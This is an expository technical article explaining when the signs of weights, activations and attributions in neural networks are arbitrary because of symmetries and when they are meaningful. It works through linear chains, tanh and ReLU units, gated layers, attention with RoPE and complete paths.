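# Reading plus and minus signs in the weights and attributions of neural networks

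## What a negative number inside a network can mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections, and nobody chooses their individual values. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its output, using its weights and the numbers that pass through it on particular inputs. Many of these numbers are negative. A minus sign sometimes means that one part of the network holds another back, as an inhibitory synapse does in the brain. In many networks, however, this interpretation is meaningless, because signs can be flipped in matched pairs without affecting what the network computes.

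The smallest network that behaves this way has one input x, one intermediate value and one output y:

y = b·a·x

The network multiplies the input x by a, which gives the intermediate value h = a·x, and then multiplies h by b to give the output y. With a = 2 and b = −3, an input of 1 gives h = 2 and y = −6. With a = −2 and b = 3, the same input gives h = −2 and again y = −6. Both versions compute y = −6x, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell them apart, even though the first weight is positive in one and negative in the other. The sentence "the first weight is inhibitory" is therefore neither true nor false of what the network computes. The product of the weights is −6 in both versions, so it is a fact about the network, as is its consequence that a larger input gives a smaller output.

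Training does not settle the sign of a either. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to that weight. For a the slope is E′·b·x and for b it is E′·a·x, where E′ is the slope of the error with respect to y. Reversing the signs of both starting weights leaves y, and therefore E′, unchanged, but it reverses the sign of both slopes. Every later step then mirrors the original one, and training ends at (−a, −b) instead of (a, b). *Exploring neural oscillations during speech perception via surrogate gradient spiking neural networks* (2024) notes that designers commonly draw starting weights from a distribution symmetric around zero. This makes the two endings equally likely, so a is as likely to end up negative as positive.

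*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a functional symmetry as a change of weights that leaves the output the same for every input. In a network of two weight matrices with nothing nonlinear between them, any invertible matrix g gives one, because W₂W₁ = (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁). The two-weight example is the case where g is the single number −1. A sign symmetry is a symmetry that only reverses signs. A hidden unit that it can reverse is a sign-free unit, and the unit's orientation is the choice of which direction counts as positive. In statistical terms, the weights are only partially identified. According to the notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), input-output behaviour can determine at most the set of weight settings that produce it. Here that set is every pair with product −6, and it has two branches, one where the first weight is positive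 and one where it is negative.

Signs can be arbitrary in the same way in language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter model into subcomponents, each the product of a writing vector U and a reading vector V. Negating both vectors does not change the product, so the absolute sign of a subcomponent's activation is arbitrary. The researchers warned a second language model of this when they had it write labels for 10,000 subcomponents. Relative signs are still informative. If a subcomponent's activation is +5 on some words and −5 on others, the two groups have opposite signs whichever orientation is chosen, and they may correspond to two distinct roles.

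### The parts of a network

Most networks have many inputs and put a nonlinear step between multiplications. A hidden unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function, whose output is called the unit's activation. ReLU, a common choice, returns zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Another choice, tanh, maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1, and reversing the sign of the sum reverses the sign of the output (tanh(−z) = −tanh(z)). A factorised network is any network that computes its output from its input in this way, using several weight matrices with hidden units between them.

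Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Some layers consist of hidden units like those just described. The others are attention layers, which move information between tokens. An attention layer has several heads. In each head, one matrix product, the QK circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to, and another, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from them.

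A transformer's final output is a logit, or score, for every token that might come next. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A negative logit is therefore not evidence against a token. If two tokens have logits of −2 and −5, the first gets about 95% of their combined probability, the same share it would get if the logits were 8 and 5.

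An attribution is a number that measures how much one part of a network (the source) contributed to another part or to the output (the target) on a given input. A common method multiplies the target's sensitivity to the source by the source's current value. Bushnaq and colleagues also multiply by a factor between 0 and 1 for how much the source matters on that input. Without that factor, the attribution from the hidden unit to the output of the two-weight network is b·h, which is −6x in both versions. The attribution from the input to the hidden unit is a·x, which is 2x in one version and −2x in the other, because an attribution's sign depends on any arbitrary choice of sign at either end.

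### Stored signs, effects and associations

Writers on neural networks use "negative" to describe stored weights, causal effects and statistical associations. An effect is negative if raising one part lowers another. An association is negative if, across a dataset, high values of one quantity tend to go with low values of the other. The three signs can easily differ for the same two parts of a network.

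If y = abx, with a = −2 and b = −3, then y = 6x, so the input has a positive effect on the output even though both weights are negative. The same can happen in larger networks. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks in which every weight is zero or negative. With an even number of layers and non-decreasing activation functions, the sign reversals cancel, so raising an input can never lower the output. Reading each weight separately would wrongly suggest that the inputs inhibit the output.

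An effect and an association can also have opposite signs. Suppose y = x + 3z, and z is close to −x in the data. Raising x alone by one raises y by one, but across the data y is close to −2x, so larger values of x go with smaller values of y. Two units can also be negatively correlated with no connection between them, as when one is active on French text and the other on German text. Conversely, a model can use an input that is unrelated to the target, often with a negative weight, to subtract noise from another input. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

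Causal experiments only partly remove the trouble with stored signs for a sign-free unit. In the two-weight network, raising h by one changes y by −3 in one version and by +3 in the other, because "raising" h means opposite things in the two. Correlations between h and anything else also change sign. But setting h to zero takes the output from −6x to 0 in both versions. The effect of x on y is also −6 in both, since reversing the sign of x or y would change the function. A chain whose two ends have fixed signs in this way, such as one from an input token to an output logit, is a complete path.

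### Where the signs are not free

All of this assumes a network without sign constraints, which excludes several familiar cases. One is non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of data by the product of two matrices with no negative entries. Flipping the signs of a column in one matrix and the matching row in the other would preserve the product, but it would also create negative entries, which aren't allowed.

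Units that cannot go below zero are the more important exception for interpretability. With a ReLU, the small network becomes y = b·max(0, a·x). If a = 2 and b = −3, the inputs 1 and −1 give −6 and 0. If a = −2 and b = 3, they give 0 and 6. Reversing both signs now changes the function, so it is no longer a symmetry. As Zhao and colleagues explain, the weights can still be rescaled without changing the function, for example by doubling a and halving b, but only by positive factors. A negative b therefore means that the unit lowers y whenever it is active. The signs of the outgoing weights of transcoder features can be read the same way, because a transcoder is a trained stand-in for a network layer whose units are never negative.

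There is some evidence that weight signs carry content in networks of this sort. In *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce removed either the positive or the negative inputs in image-recognition networks. Removing positive inputs disrupted the structure of the object, while removing negative inputs mostly altered background texture. This division disappeared when activations were not rectified and so could fall below zero. Part of the reason may be that a negative weight multiplied by a negative activation makes a positive contribution, so the sign of a weight no longer determines the direction of its input's effect.

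*Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) states Dale's law as a rule that each biological neuron has a fixed excitatory or inhibitory identity, and all its outgoing effects share one sign. An excitatory neuron makes the neurons it connects to more likely to fire, and an inhibitory one makes them less likely to fire. "Inhibitory" therefore describes the whole cell. An ordinary artificial unit may have an outgoing weight of 0.5 to one unit and −0.8 to another, so "inhibitory" describes a connection rather than the unit, even when ReLU keeps the unit's output from going negative.

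The weights of ordinary networks do not settle into fixed signs early in training. *Feedback alignment in deep convolutional networks* (2018) tracked sign changes and found many still happening after 300,000 training batches. Preventing weights from changing sign slowed learning sharply, even when the constraint was imposed late in training.

A minus sign in front of a weight matrix guarantees inhibition only if the matrix has no negative entries. *Interneurons accelerate learning dynamics in recurrent neural networks for statistical adaptation* (2022) models a circuit in which one matrix, with a plus sign in front, carries signals from principal neurons to interneurons, and another, with a minus sign in front, carries signals back. This matches the biology, where the return connections are inhibitory, but the paper calls the match "superficial" because either matrix can have negative entries.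 It therefore sets every negative entry to zero after each training step, so that the minus sign does mean inhibition.

### Why designers leave signs unconstrained

Although constraints make signs readable, the main reason not to impose them everywhere is that a network with no negative weights can compute very little. *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (Wang, Powell and colleagues, 2022) proves this for feedforward networks, in which signals run one way from input to output. A weighted sum with non-negative weights cannot fall when one of its inputs rises. A non-decreasing activation function, such as ReLU or tanh, keeps that property, and so does stacking layers. Biases don't change this because they only shift the sums. The whole network is therefore monotone, meaning that raising an input cannot lower any output.

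That rules out even "exclusive or" (XOR), which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and give 0 otherwise. A monotone function F must satisfy F(1,0) ≤ F(1,1), whereas XOR needs the left side to be 1 and the right side 0. Whatever the size of the network, it will be wrong by at least one half on one of those two inputs. A single negative weight is enough to repair this. With ReLU units,

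ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four cases, and its only negative weight is the −2 (the −1 is a bias). Wang and colleagues show that non-negative networks also fail whenever the inputs belonging to one class form a closed region, such as a disc in the plane, since the output would have to rise on the way in and fall on the way out.

The loss is even worse with ReLU. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) points out that non-negative weights and a convex activation function make the whole network convex, so its slope can never decrease. The network therefore cannot represent even a simple monotone function like min(x, 1), which rises and then levels off. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) likewise finds that the restriction severely limits which monotone functions a ReLU network can express. However, *Advancing Constrained Monotonic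 Neural Networks* proves that four layers with ReLU can approximate any monotone function if every weight is non-positive instead.

Dale's law is a milder constraint than a ban on negative weights because it allows inhibitory units alongside excitatory ones. Its drawbacks are correspondingly smaller and more disputed. *Exploring neural oscillations during speech perception via surrogate gradient spiking neural networks* describes the usual result as slightly reduced performance. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) acknowledges that simply fixing each unit as excitatory or inhibitory often makes training slower or less stable, but argues that the constraint can help recurrent networks, which feed their own past state back in. For now, the standard practice is to let the signs be set during training, and anyone studying the finished network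 has to find out which ones matter.

### From a sign to a causal claim

A component suppresses an output if it lowers that output relative to its alternatives. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave their model the words "The princess lost", it assigned "her" a probability of 0.586. After they ablated (removed) one subcomponent in the last attention layer, the top prediction became "his". This raises the question of whether that subcomponent suppresses "his", and how one would check.

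The first step is to find which signs the architecture leaves arbitrary. U and V can change sign together, so neither the sign of the subcomponent's activation nor the sign of its writing vector is informative on its own. The second step is to compute a quantity that does not change when both flip, such as the activation multiplied by U's direct effect on the logit difference ("his" minus "her"). A convention for orientation can then keep labels and plots consistent, but it is not evidence for anything. In their analysis of attention, the same researchers orient each query and key subcomponent by the sign of its average activation on the tokens where it matters. The causal claim comes last and needs its own test, because the switch to "his" would occur whether the subcomponent had been pushing "his" down against every alternative or only pushing "her" up.

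## Finding which signs are arbitrary in an architecture

To find out whether a hidden unit's sign is arbitrary, reverse everything that enters the unit and check whether reversing everything that leaves it restores the original function. Suppose a unit receives the sum z = w·x + b, applies an activation function σ, and passes the result on through an outgoing weight a. Its contribution to the next layer is a·σ(z). Reversing the incoming weights and the bias turns z into −z, and reversing the outgoing weight turns a into −a, so the contribution becomes −a·σ(−z). The old and new contributions agree for every z exactly when

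σ(−z) = −σ(z)

Mathematicians call a function with this property odd. If the unit has several outgoing weights, all of them must flip. Flips of different units are independent, so a network with n sign-free units has 2ⁿ sign patterns that compute the same function.

### Linear chains

Without an activation function, σ(z) is just z, which is odd, so every hidden unit passes the test. As noted earlier, linear chains also allow any invertible matrix M to go in with its inverse, and Zhao and colleagues show where the biases fit in:

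W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁x + Mb₁) + b₂

A sign flip is the case where M has only 1s and −1s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Other choices of M can mix the hidden units, which can change the sign of an outgoing weight without flipping its unit. For example, suppose the hidden units are h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the output is y = h₁ + h₂. If h₁′ = x₁ + 2x₂ replaces the first unit, the same output is y = h₁′ − h₂. The second unit still equals x₂, but its outgoing weight has changed from 1 to −1. So in a linear chain, choosing a unit's orientation is not enough to make the sign of its outgoing weight meaningful.

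### Tanh and other odd activations

Tanh is odd, so

−a·tanh(−w·x − b) = a·tanh(w·x + b)

The bias has to change sign along with the weights. A unit with w = 2, b = −1 and a = 3 is equivalent to one with w = −2, b = 1 and a = −3, but not to one with w = −2, b = −1 and a = −3.

Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two irreducible networks of this kind, each with one hidden layer, compute the same function, then reordering the hidden units of one and flipping some of their signs gives the other. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) sets out the conditions for a network with a single output to be irreducible. Every hidden unit must have a non-zero outgoing weight and at least one non-zero incoming weight, not counting the bias. No two hidden units may have identical incoming weights and biases, or exactly opposite ones. Sussmann showed that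 a network is irreducible exactly when no smaller network computes the same function.

An irreducible network with n hidden units therefore belongs to a family of exactly 2ⁿ·n! equivalent networks, since there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which units to flip and n! ways to order them. No two combinations give the same weights. If they did, either two different units would have equal or opposite incoming weights and biases, or one unit would equal its own negative, so all its incoming weights would be zero. The irreducibility conditions exclude both cases. With ten hidden units, the family has 1,024 × 3,628,800 members, or about 3.7 billion. Flipping a unit pairs each network with another in which that unit's weights have the opposite signs, so a stored weight that is never zero is positive in half the family and negative in the other half.

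Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen extended the result to deeper tanh networks in 1993. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu note in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* that the extension covers only analytic changes of weights (those that a power series can describe), which leaves out changes that exist only at special weight values. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, settled the general question for feedforward networks with tanh and a class of similar activations. They also note that all such theorems assume knowledge of the function on every possible input. Networks that agree only on a finite dataset can differ in more ways. For example, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR and obtained six solutions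 in two families. The two families solve the task with different functions, so no symmetry connects them.

The logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is not odd, but its signs are arbitrary all the same. It satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), which gives

a·σ(w·x + b) = a − a·σ(−w·x − b)

The incoming and outgoing weights flip as before, and the next layer's bias absorbs the constant a. Theiss and colleagues call an activation "constant-odd" if it is a constant plus an odd function. The sigmoid is one example, so a unit's sign can be arbitrary even though its output is always positive. Flipping a sigmoid unit changes its output from how far the unit is on to how far it is off, and the network can use either.

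### ReLU, GELU and SiLU

ReLU fails the test, as the earlier example with inputs of 1 and −1 showed. In *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks*, Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result about which invertible matrices can move from one side of an activation function to the other without changing the output. They are the matrices that reorder the units and multiply each by a number, which must be positive for ReLU and either 1 or −1 for tanh and sine.

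Many language models use GELU and SiLU, which are smooth variants of ReLU. SiLU(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, and GELU(z) is z times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Neither is an odd function, so the sign of a unit that uses one of them is not arbitrary. Both are slightly negative for negative z, with minimums of about −0.28 for SiLU and −0.17 for GELU. A negative outgoing weight therefore lowers its target when the unit's activation is positive but raises it slightly when the activation is negative.

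These three functions have an exception in common. ReLU satisfies

z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z)

and *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same identity for SiLU and GELU. It holds because each function is z/2 plus an even function (one with the same value at z and −z), and the even part cancels in the subtraction. Writing f for any of the three, f(z) = z + f(−z). One can therefore reverse a unit's incoming weights and bias, leave its outgoing weight alone, and repair the function by adding a linear term.

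A single unit usually has nowhere to put the linear term, but a pair of units can cancel each other's. Take one unit with input z and outgoing weight 1, and another with input z − 1 and outgoing weight −1. Applying the identity to both gives

f(z) − f(z − 1) = 1 + f(−z) − f(1 − z)

With ReLU, both sides are the same ramp, which stays at 0 until z = 0, climbs to 1 at z = 1, and then stays flat. The unit with the positive outgoing weight becomes active as z rises on the left side, but as z falls on the right side. The function alone therefore doesn't determine whether that unit responds to high z or to low z.

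If a linear route from z to the output runs alongside the units, two units can also exchange the signs of their outgoing weights:

2·f(z) − f(−z) = −f(z) + 2·f(−z) + 3z

Such trades are possible only by coincidence. Petzka and colleagues prove that in networks with one hidden ReLU layer, reordering and positive rescaling are the only symmetries once redundant units are merged and two cases are excluded. In one, two units switch on at the same boundary in input space. In the other, the linear terms of some group of units add up to a constant, as they do in the ramp. Training is unlikely to produce either case exactly, although Petzka and colleagues note that coming close to one could still matter.

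Deeper ReLU networks have more exceptions, and these do not depend on exact coincidences. One arises when two units are active on every input, so that they behave linearly. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are outputs of an earlier ReLU layer and therefore never negative, and that two units copy them and feed an output with weights 1 and 3. Replace the units by 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂. Outgoing weights of −1/3 and 5/3 then give the same output, since

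−(1/3)(2x₁ + x₂) + (5/3)(x₁ + 2x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂

The first unit's outgoing weight has changed sign even though every incoming weight is still positive or zero. Petzka and colleagues describe this mechanism but doubt that it is common. In a small image classifier they trained, about half the incoming weights of every unit were negative, which makes a unit with only positive weights very unlikely. They add that other things can also make a unit always active.

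*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) lists further mechanisms. One involves two units in neighbouring layers that are never active on the same input. Lowering the weight between them by any amount leaves the output unchanged, because whenever the earlier unit is active, the later unit is already below zero and a lower weight only pushes it further down. A positive weight in this position could therefore be made negative. In the paper's experiments on randomly initialised networks, the estimated probability of having no hidden symmetry fell towards 0 with depth and rose towards 1 as width and input dimension grew. So for a deep ReLU network, a good default is to assume that a unit's sign is fixed, but one should check this against the unit's activations.

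Image-recognition networks often place batch normalisation between the weighted sum and the ReLU. It subtracts the sum's average over a batch of examples, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift. Flipping the signs of all the incoming weights flips the sign of the normalised sum, and flipping the sign of γ as well restores the ReLU's original input. The incoming weights of such a unit therefore have arbitrary signs until they are multiplied by γ, while the outgoing weights have fixed signs.

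### Attention heads

An attention head computes a query vector q = W_Q·x for the attending token and a key vector k = W_K·x for each token it might attend to. The dot product q·k is the score that determines how much attention each token gets. Each coordinate of q multiplies only the matching coordinate of k, so reversing the signs of both leaves the score unchanged. More generally, any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between q and k in the dot product without changing the score. Similarly, a matrix and its inverse can be inserted between W_V, which reads information from the attended token, and W_O, which writes it to the residual stream, without changing the head's output.

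A sign flip in one chain cannot cancel a flip in the other. Flipping every sign in W_Q alone would flip the sign of every attention score, so the head would attend most to the tokens it used to attend to least. Flipping every sign in W_V alone would flip the sign of the head's output. In many recent models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so a flip in the shared keys needs a matching flip in every query head that uses them.

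Most current language models also use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which restricts the freedom of queries and keys. RoPE groups the coordinates of q and k into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R(t) stands for all these rotations at position t, the score between a query at position m and a key at position n is

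(R(m)q)·(R(n)k) = q·R(n − m)k

If we replace q by Aq and k by Bk, where A and B are matrices, the score stays the same for all queries and keys only if AᵀR(t)B = R(t) at every distance t. At t = 0 there is no rotation, so AᵀB must be the identity, and therefore Aᵀ = B⁻¹. The condition then becomes B⁻¹R(t)B = R(t), which means B must commute with every rotation R(t).

Reversing the sign of one coordinate of a plane does not commute with rotating the plane. A reflection followed by a clockwise turn gives the same result as an anticlockwise turn followed by the reflection. Reversing both signs does commute with rotation, because it is a rotation by 180 degrees. For a query q = (1, 2) and a key k = (4, 1), the score is 6 at distance zero and 7 at a distance that turns the key by 90 degrees, to (−1, 4).

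| Coordinates reversed in q and k | Score with no turn | Score after a 90-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 |
| First only | 6 | −7 |
| Both | 6 | 7 |

So signs in the queries and keys flip one plane at a time. Within a plane, one can also rotate q and k together by any angle, or stretch one and shrink the other by the same factor. If every plane turns at its own speed, as in standard RoPE, no other linear change commutes with RoPE's rotations. A 90-degree turn sends (1, 2) to (−2, 1), so the sign of a single stored coordinate is still uninformative, even though it cannot flip alone. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that this smaller set of changes, together with any invertible matrix between values and outputs and any reordering of heads, accounts for all the symmetries of attention with RoPE. The restriction applies only to queries and keys, because RoPE does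 not rotate the values.

### Gated layers

In many recent language models, including the Llama family, the hidden units between attention layers are gated. Each unit has two incoming weight vectors, g (the gate) and u (the "up" vector), and one outgoing vector d (the "down" vector). In the SwiGLU version, the unit adds this to the residual stream:

SiLU(g·x)·(u·x)·d

Reversing the signs of u and d together leaves the function unchanged, but reversing the sign of g changes it because SiLU is not odd. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) attributes the difference between gated and plain layers to the flip acting on the branch without a nonlinearity. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that u can be multiplied by any positive or negative number if d is divided by the same number. According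 to *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026), even positive rescaling of the gate changes the function, because doubling SiLU's input does not double its output.

This changes how one may read a neuron in newer models. In a plain GELU layer, a unit that writes towards the logit of "Paris" and has a large positive activation promotes "Paris". In a SwiGLU layer, retraining from a mirrored starting point would give a model with identical outputs in which the same unit writes away from "Paris" and has a large negative activation, so the sign of the activation or of the outgoing vector alone doesn't show whether the unit promotes "Paris". The flip also reverses the gradients with respect to u and d, a special case of the rescaling result in *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026).

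The position of the nonlinearity determines which vectors can flip sign without changing the output. A bilinear layer has no nonlinearity, so each unit contributes (g·x)(u·x)·d, and any two of the three vectors can flip together. This gives each unit four equivalent sign patterns. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) compares the usual gated layer with one that applies the activation function to the product, as in σ((g·x)(u·x))·d. In the second layer, g and u can flip together because (g·x)(u·x) stays the same, but the sign of d is fixed for a function such as ReLU.

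Since SiLU(−z) = SiLU(z) − z, reversing the gate's sign subtracts (g·x)(u·x)·d from the unit's output. As with ReLU, other units can in principle make up for this, but they would have to add back exactly that term, so the gate's sign is fixed in practice.

### The residual stream

Each coordinate of the residual stream also works like a hidden unit, with many parts of the model writing to it and reading from it. Reversing a coordinate's sign means reversing the sign of every weight that writes to it, including the token embeddings, and every weight that reads from it, including those that produce the logits. Whether this leaves the model's output unchanged depends on the normalisation that most transformers apply before each layer reads the stream.

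RMSNorm divides the vector by the square root of the mean of its squared coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Flipping a coordinate's sign leaves its square unchanged, so each sign can be flipped independently. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* uses these sign flips, together with reordering, to relate the coordinates of different models.

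LayerNorm first subtracts the average of all the coordinates. The vector (3, 1, 2) has an average of 2, so it becomes (1, −1, 0). Reversing the first coordinate should only change the sign of the first coordinate in the result, giving (−1, −1, 0). But (−3, 1, 2) has an average of 0, so the subtraction leaves it unchanged. A single coordinate therefore cannot flip under LayerNorm. All of them can reverse together if LayerNorm's learned biases reverse too. Moving the subtraction into the weights that write to the stream gives an equivalent network with RMSNorm, where coordinates can flip separately again.

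A stored weight connects two ends, and its sign is meaningful only if both ends have a fixed sign. If s₁ and s₂ are each −1 when the corresponding end has flipped and 1 otherwise, the weight is multiplied by s₁·s₂. The gate in a SwiGLU unit has a fixed orientation, but a single gate weight on one residual-stream coordinate still has an arbitrary sign under RMSNorm, because that coordinate can flip. The dot product of the gate vector with a particular token's embedding does not change, because both vectors change sign in the same coordinates. Signs along complete paths are not arbitrary for the same reason.

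### Singular vectors, adapters and subcomponents

Researchers also create sign-free units when they factorise a matrix that the network stores whole. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms s·p·rᵀ, where s is a non-negative number (the singular value), p is a direction the matrix writes to and r is a direction it reads from. Flipping the signs of both p and r gives the same term, so software can return either version. If two singular values are equal, the directions are not unique either, because rotating the two p directions and the two r directions by the same angle leaves the sum unchanged.

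A low-rank adapter is a small addition to a trained matrix, used to fine-tune a large model without retraining all its weights. It replaces W with W + BA, where A maps the input to a few numbers, say eight, and B maps these back to the full width. B and A thus form a linear chain with eight hidden units. Flipping the signs of any column of B and the matching row of A leaves BA unchanged, and so does replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A for any invertible 8 × 8 matrix M. It is therefore meaningless to compare two adapters by the entries of B and A rather than by their products BA.

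In the rank-one subcomponents of Bushnaq and colleagues, U and V can flip signs together but cannot mix with the vectors of other subcomponents, because the method treats each subcomponent as a separate part that it can remove individually. The orientation of singular vectors and subcomponents is a matter of convention.

| Part | What can be flipped | What is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Unit in a linear chain | Incoming and outgoing weights together; any invertible mixing of units also works | The product of the matrices |
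| Tanh unit | Incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together | Each incoming weight times each outgoing weight |
| Sigmoid unit | As for tanh, with a constant added to the next layer's bias | Each incoming weight times each outgoing weight |
| ReLU, GELU or SiLU unit; transcoder feature | Nothing, apart from the special cases above | The unit's orientation |
| ReLU unit after batch normalisation | Incoming weights with the learned scale γ | γ times the incoming weights; the outgoing weights |
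| Queries and keys without RoPE | The same coordinate in W_Q and W_K | The QK circuit |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | Both coordinates of a plane, in W_Q and W_K | The score at every distance |
| Values and outputs | The same coordinate in W_V and W_O | The OV circuit |
| SwiGLU unit | The up and down vectors together | The gate's orientation; the product of up and down |
| Bilinear unit | Any two of its three vectors | The product of all three |
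| Residual-stream coordinate, RMSNorm | Every weight that writes to it or reads from it | Dot products between writing and reading vectors |
| Residual-stream coordinate, LayerNorm | Only all coordinates at once | The signs of coordinates relative to each other |
| Singular vectors | The left and right vectors together | The singular value and the product |
| Low-rank adapter | A column of B with the matching row of A; any invertible mixing also works | The product BA |
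| Rank-one subcomponent | U and V together | The product of U and V |
| Input tokens and output logits | Nothing | Their signs |

For weights, "fixed" in this table describes only the end connected to the part named in the row, so the other end has to be checked separately.

### Where a stored sign comes from

When signs are arbitrary, the one that ends up in the file usually depends on the random starting weights. The network y = b·a·x shows how. Gradient flow is an idealised form of training in which the steps are infinitely small. With g for the slope of the error with respect to the product ab, the weights move according to

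da/dt = −g·b  and  db/dt = −g·a

It follows that a² and b² both change at the rate −2g·a·b, so their difference a² − b² stays constant. If a starts out larger in size than b, this constant is positive, so a can never reach zero. Since a moves continuously, it can't change sign, but b can.

Suppose training has to reach y = −6x from a = 1 and b = 0.5. Because a² − b² stays at 0.75 throughout, training ends at a ≈ 2.53 and b ≈ −2.37. If the starting values are a = 0.5 and b = 1, it ends at a ≈ −2.37 and b ≈ 2.53. The function is the same in both cases, and the weight that started smaller becomes negative.

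The argument also works for ordinary gradient descent on this network as long as the steps are not too large. One step of size η multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g². If η|g| < 1, this factor is positive, so the larger weight, a, stays larger in magnitude. The step in a is also smaller in magnitude than b, and therefore smaller than a, so a keeps its sign. Weight decay shrinks both weights at the same rate, so a² − b² shrinks towards zero but does not change sign.

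In a linear chain the restriction does no harm, because the smaller weight can take whichever sign the task requires. With ReLU it can prevent learning. Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (*Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, NeurIPS 2024) studied networks with one hidden layer. For each hidden unit, the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of squared outgoing weights stays constant under gradient flow. If the network has a single output and the unit's outgoing weight starts out larger in magnitude than its incoming weight vector, the outgoing weight can never change sign. Flipping the signs of the incoming weights does not compensate, because a ReLU's output is never negative.

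They demonstrated this with two hidden units that had to learn −(x₁ + x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1, which requires at least one negative outgoing weight. When both outgoing weights started positive and both units had the restriction, training failed. When only one unit had it, the other unit's outgoing weight changed sign and the network learned the function. On a breast cancer classification task, networks in which every unit had the restriction had an average test loss of 0.69 even with 256 hidden units, the same as giving every case a probability of one half. With 256 unrestricted units, the loss was 0.19.

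This obstruction is probably rare in practice. Nurisso and colleagues calculate that standard starting weights almost never produce restricted units when the input and the hidden layer are large. The obstruction also disappears when the network has more than one input and more than one output. Larger steps and optimisers such as Adam, which uses gradients from earlier steps, do not conserve the quantity exactly.

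Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, found a related problem in sparse networks, in which most of the weights are permanently zero. Their simplest case is a single unit a·ReLU(w·x) with one input, trained to compute ReLU(x), where a and w start with equal magnitude. Training succeeds only if both start positive. If a starts negative, it must pass through zero before the output can be positive, but a² = w² holds throughout training, so w would reach zero at the same moment and training would stop. If w starts negative, the unit outputs zero for positive x, where it should output x.

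Their remedy, Sign-In, stores each weight as a product of two numbers, m·v, and regularly resets them to keep m² − v² at a chosen positive value, which lets the product cross zero. Sign-In corrects a wrong sign in a, but they prove that no continuous way of rewriting the two weights can correct a wrong sign in w, though extra inputs during training can. With five inputs and a negative starting value of a, Sign-In recovered the correct sign of a in all 100 runs, and ordinary training in none.

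In larger networks, many signs do change. Gadhikar and colleagues trained ResNet50, an image-recognition network, with three methods that end with 90% of the weights at zero but use information from the full, dense network during training. About half the signs differed between the start and the end of training, as one would expect if the final signs were unrelated to the starting ones. Most of these changes came in the first ten passes through the data, and the signs were largely stable after that. They stabilized earlier than in the 2018 feedback alignment study, but the training methods were different.

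They then retrained the sparse networks using only part of what the first training had learned. With one of the three methods, keeping the final signs and drawing new random sizes gave 74.9% accuracy, against 74.7% for the original. Keeping the final sizes and drawing new random signs gave 70.9%, barely better than the 70.6% from starting from scratch. Random signs break the matched pairs that a symmetry would flip together, so the experiment is evidence that the signs jointly carry a great deal of information. Individual signs could still be arbitrary, because the experiment does not show whether any one of them could have been reversed along with its partners.

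## Computing complete paths, whose signs are not arbitrary

Flipping hidden units can change the signs of individual weights along a complete path, but not the product of those weights. A complete path runs from an input through a chain of hidden units to an output, entering each hidden unit through one weight and leaving through another. The signs of the input and output are fixed by definition. Flipping a hidden unit multiplies both of its weights on the path by −1, so the product is multiplied by (−1)² = 1 and stays the same. This is true of each unit separately, and therefore of any combination of flips.

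A path that starts or stops at a sign-free unit contains only one of that unit's weights, so its product changes sign when the unit flips. In a linear network, according to *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (2016), the sensitivity of the output to a hidden unit is the sum of all paths from that unit to the output. Flipping the unit therefore reverses the sign of the sensitivity. It also reverses the sign of the unit's activation, which comes from paths that end there, so the activation multiplied by the sensitivity stays the same.

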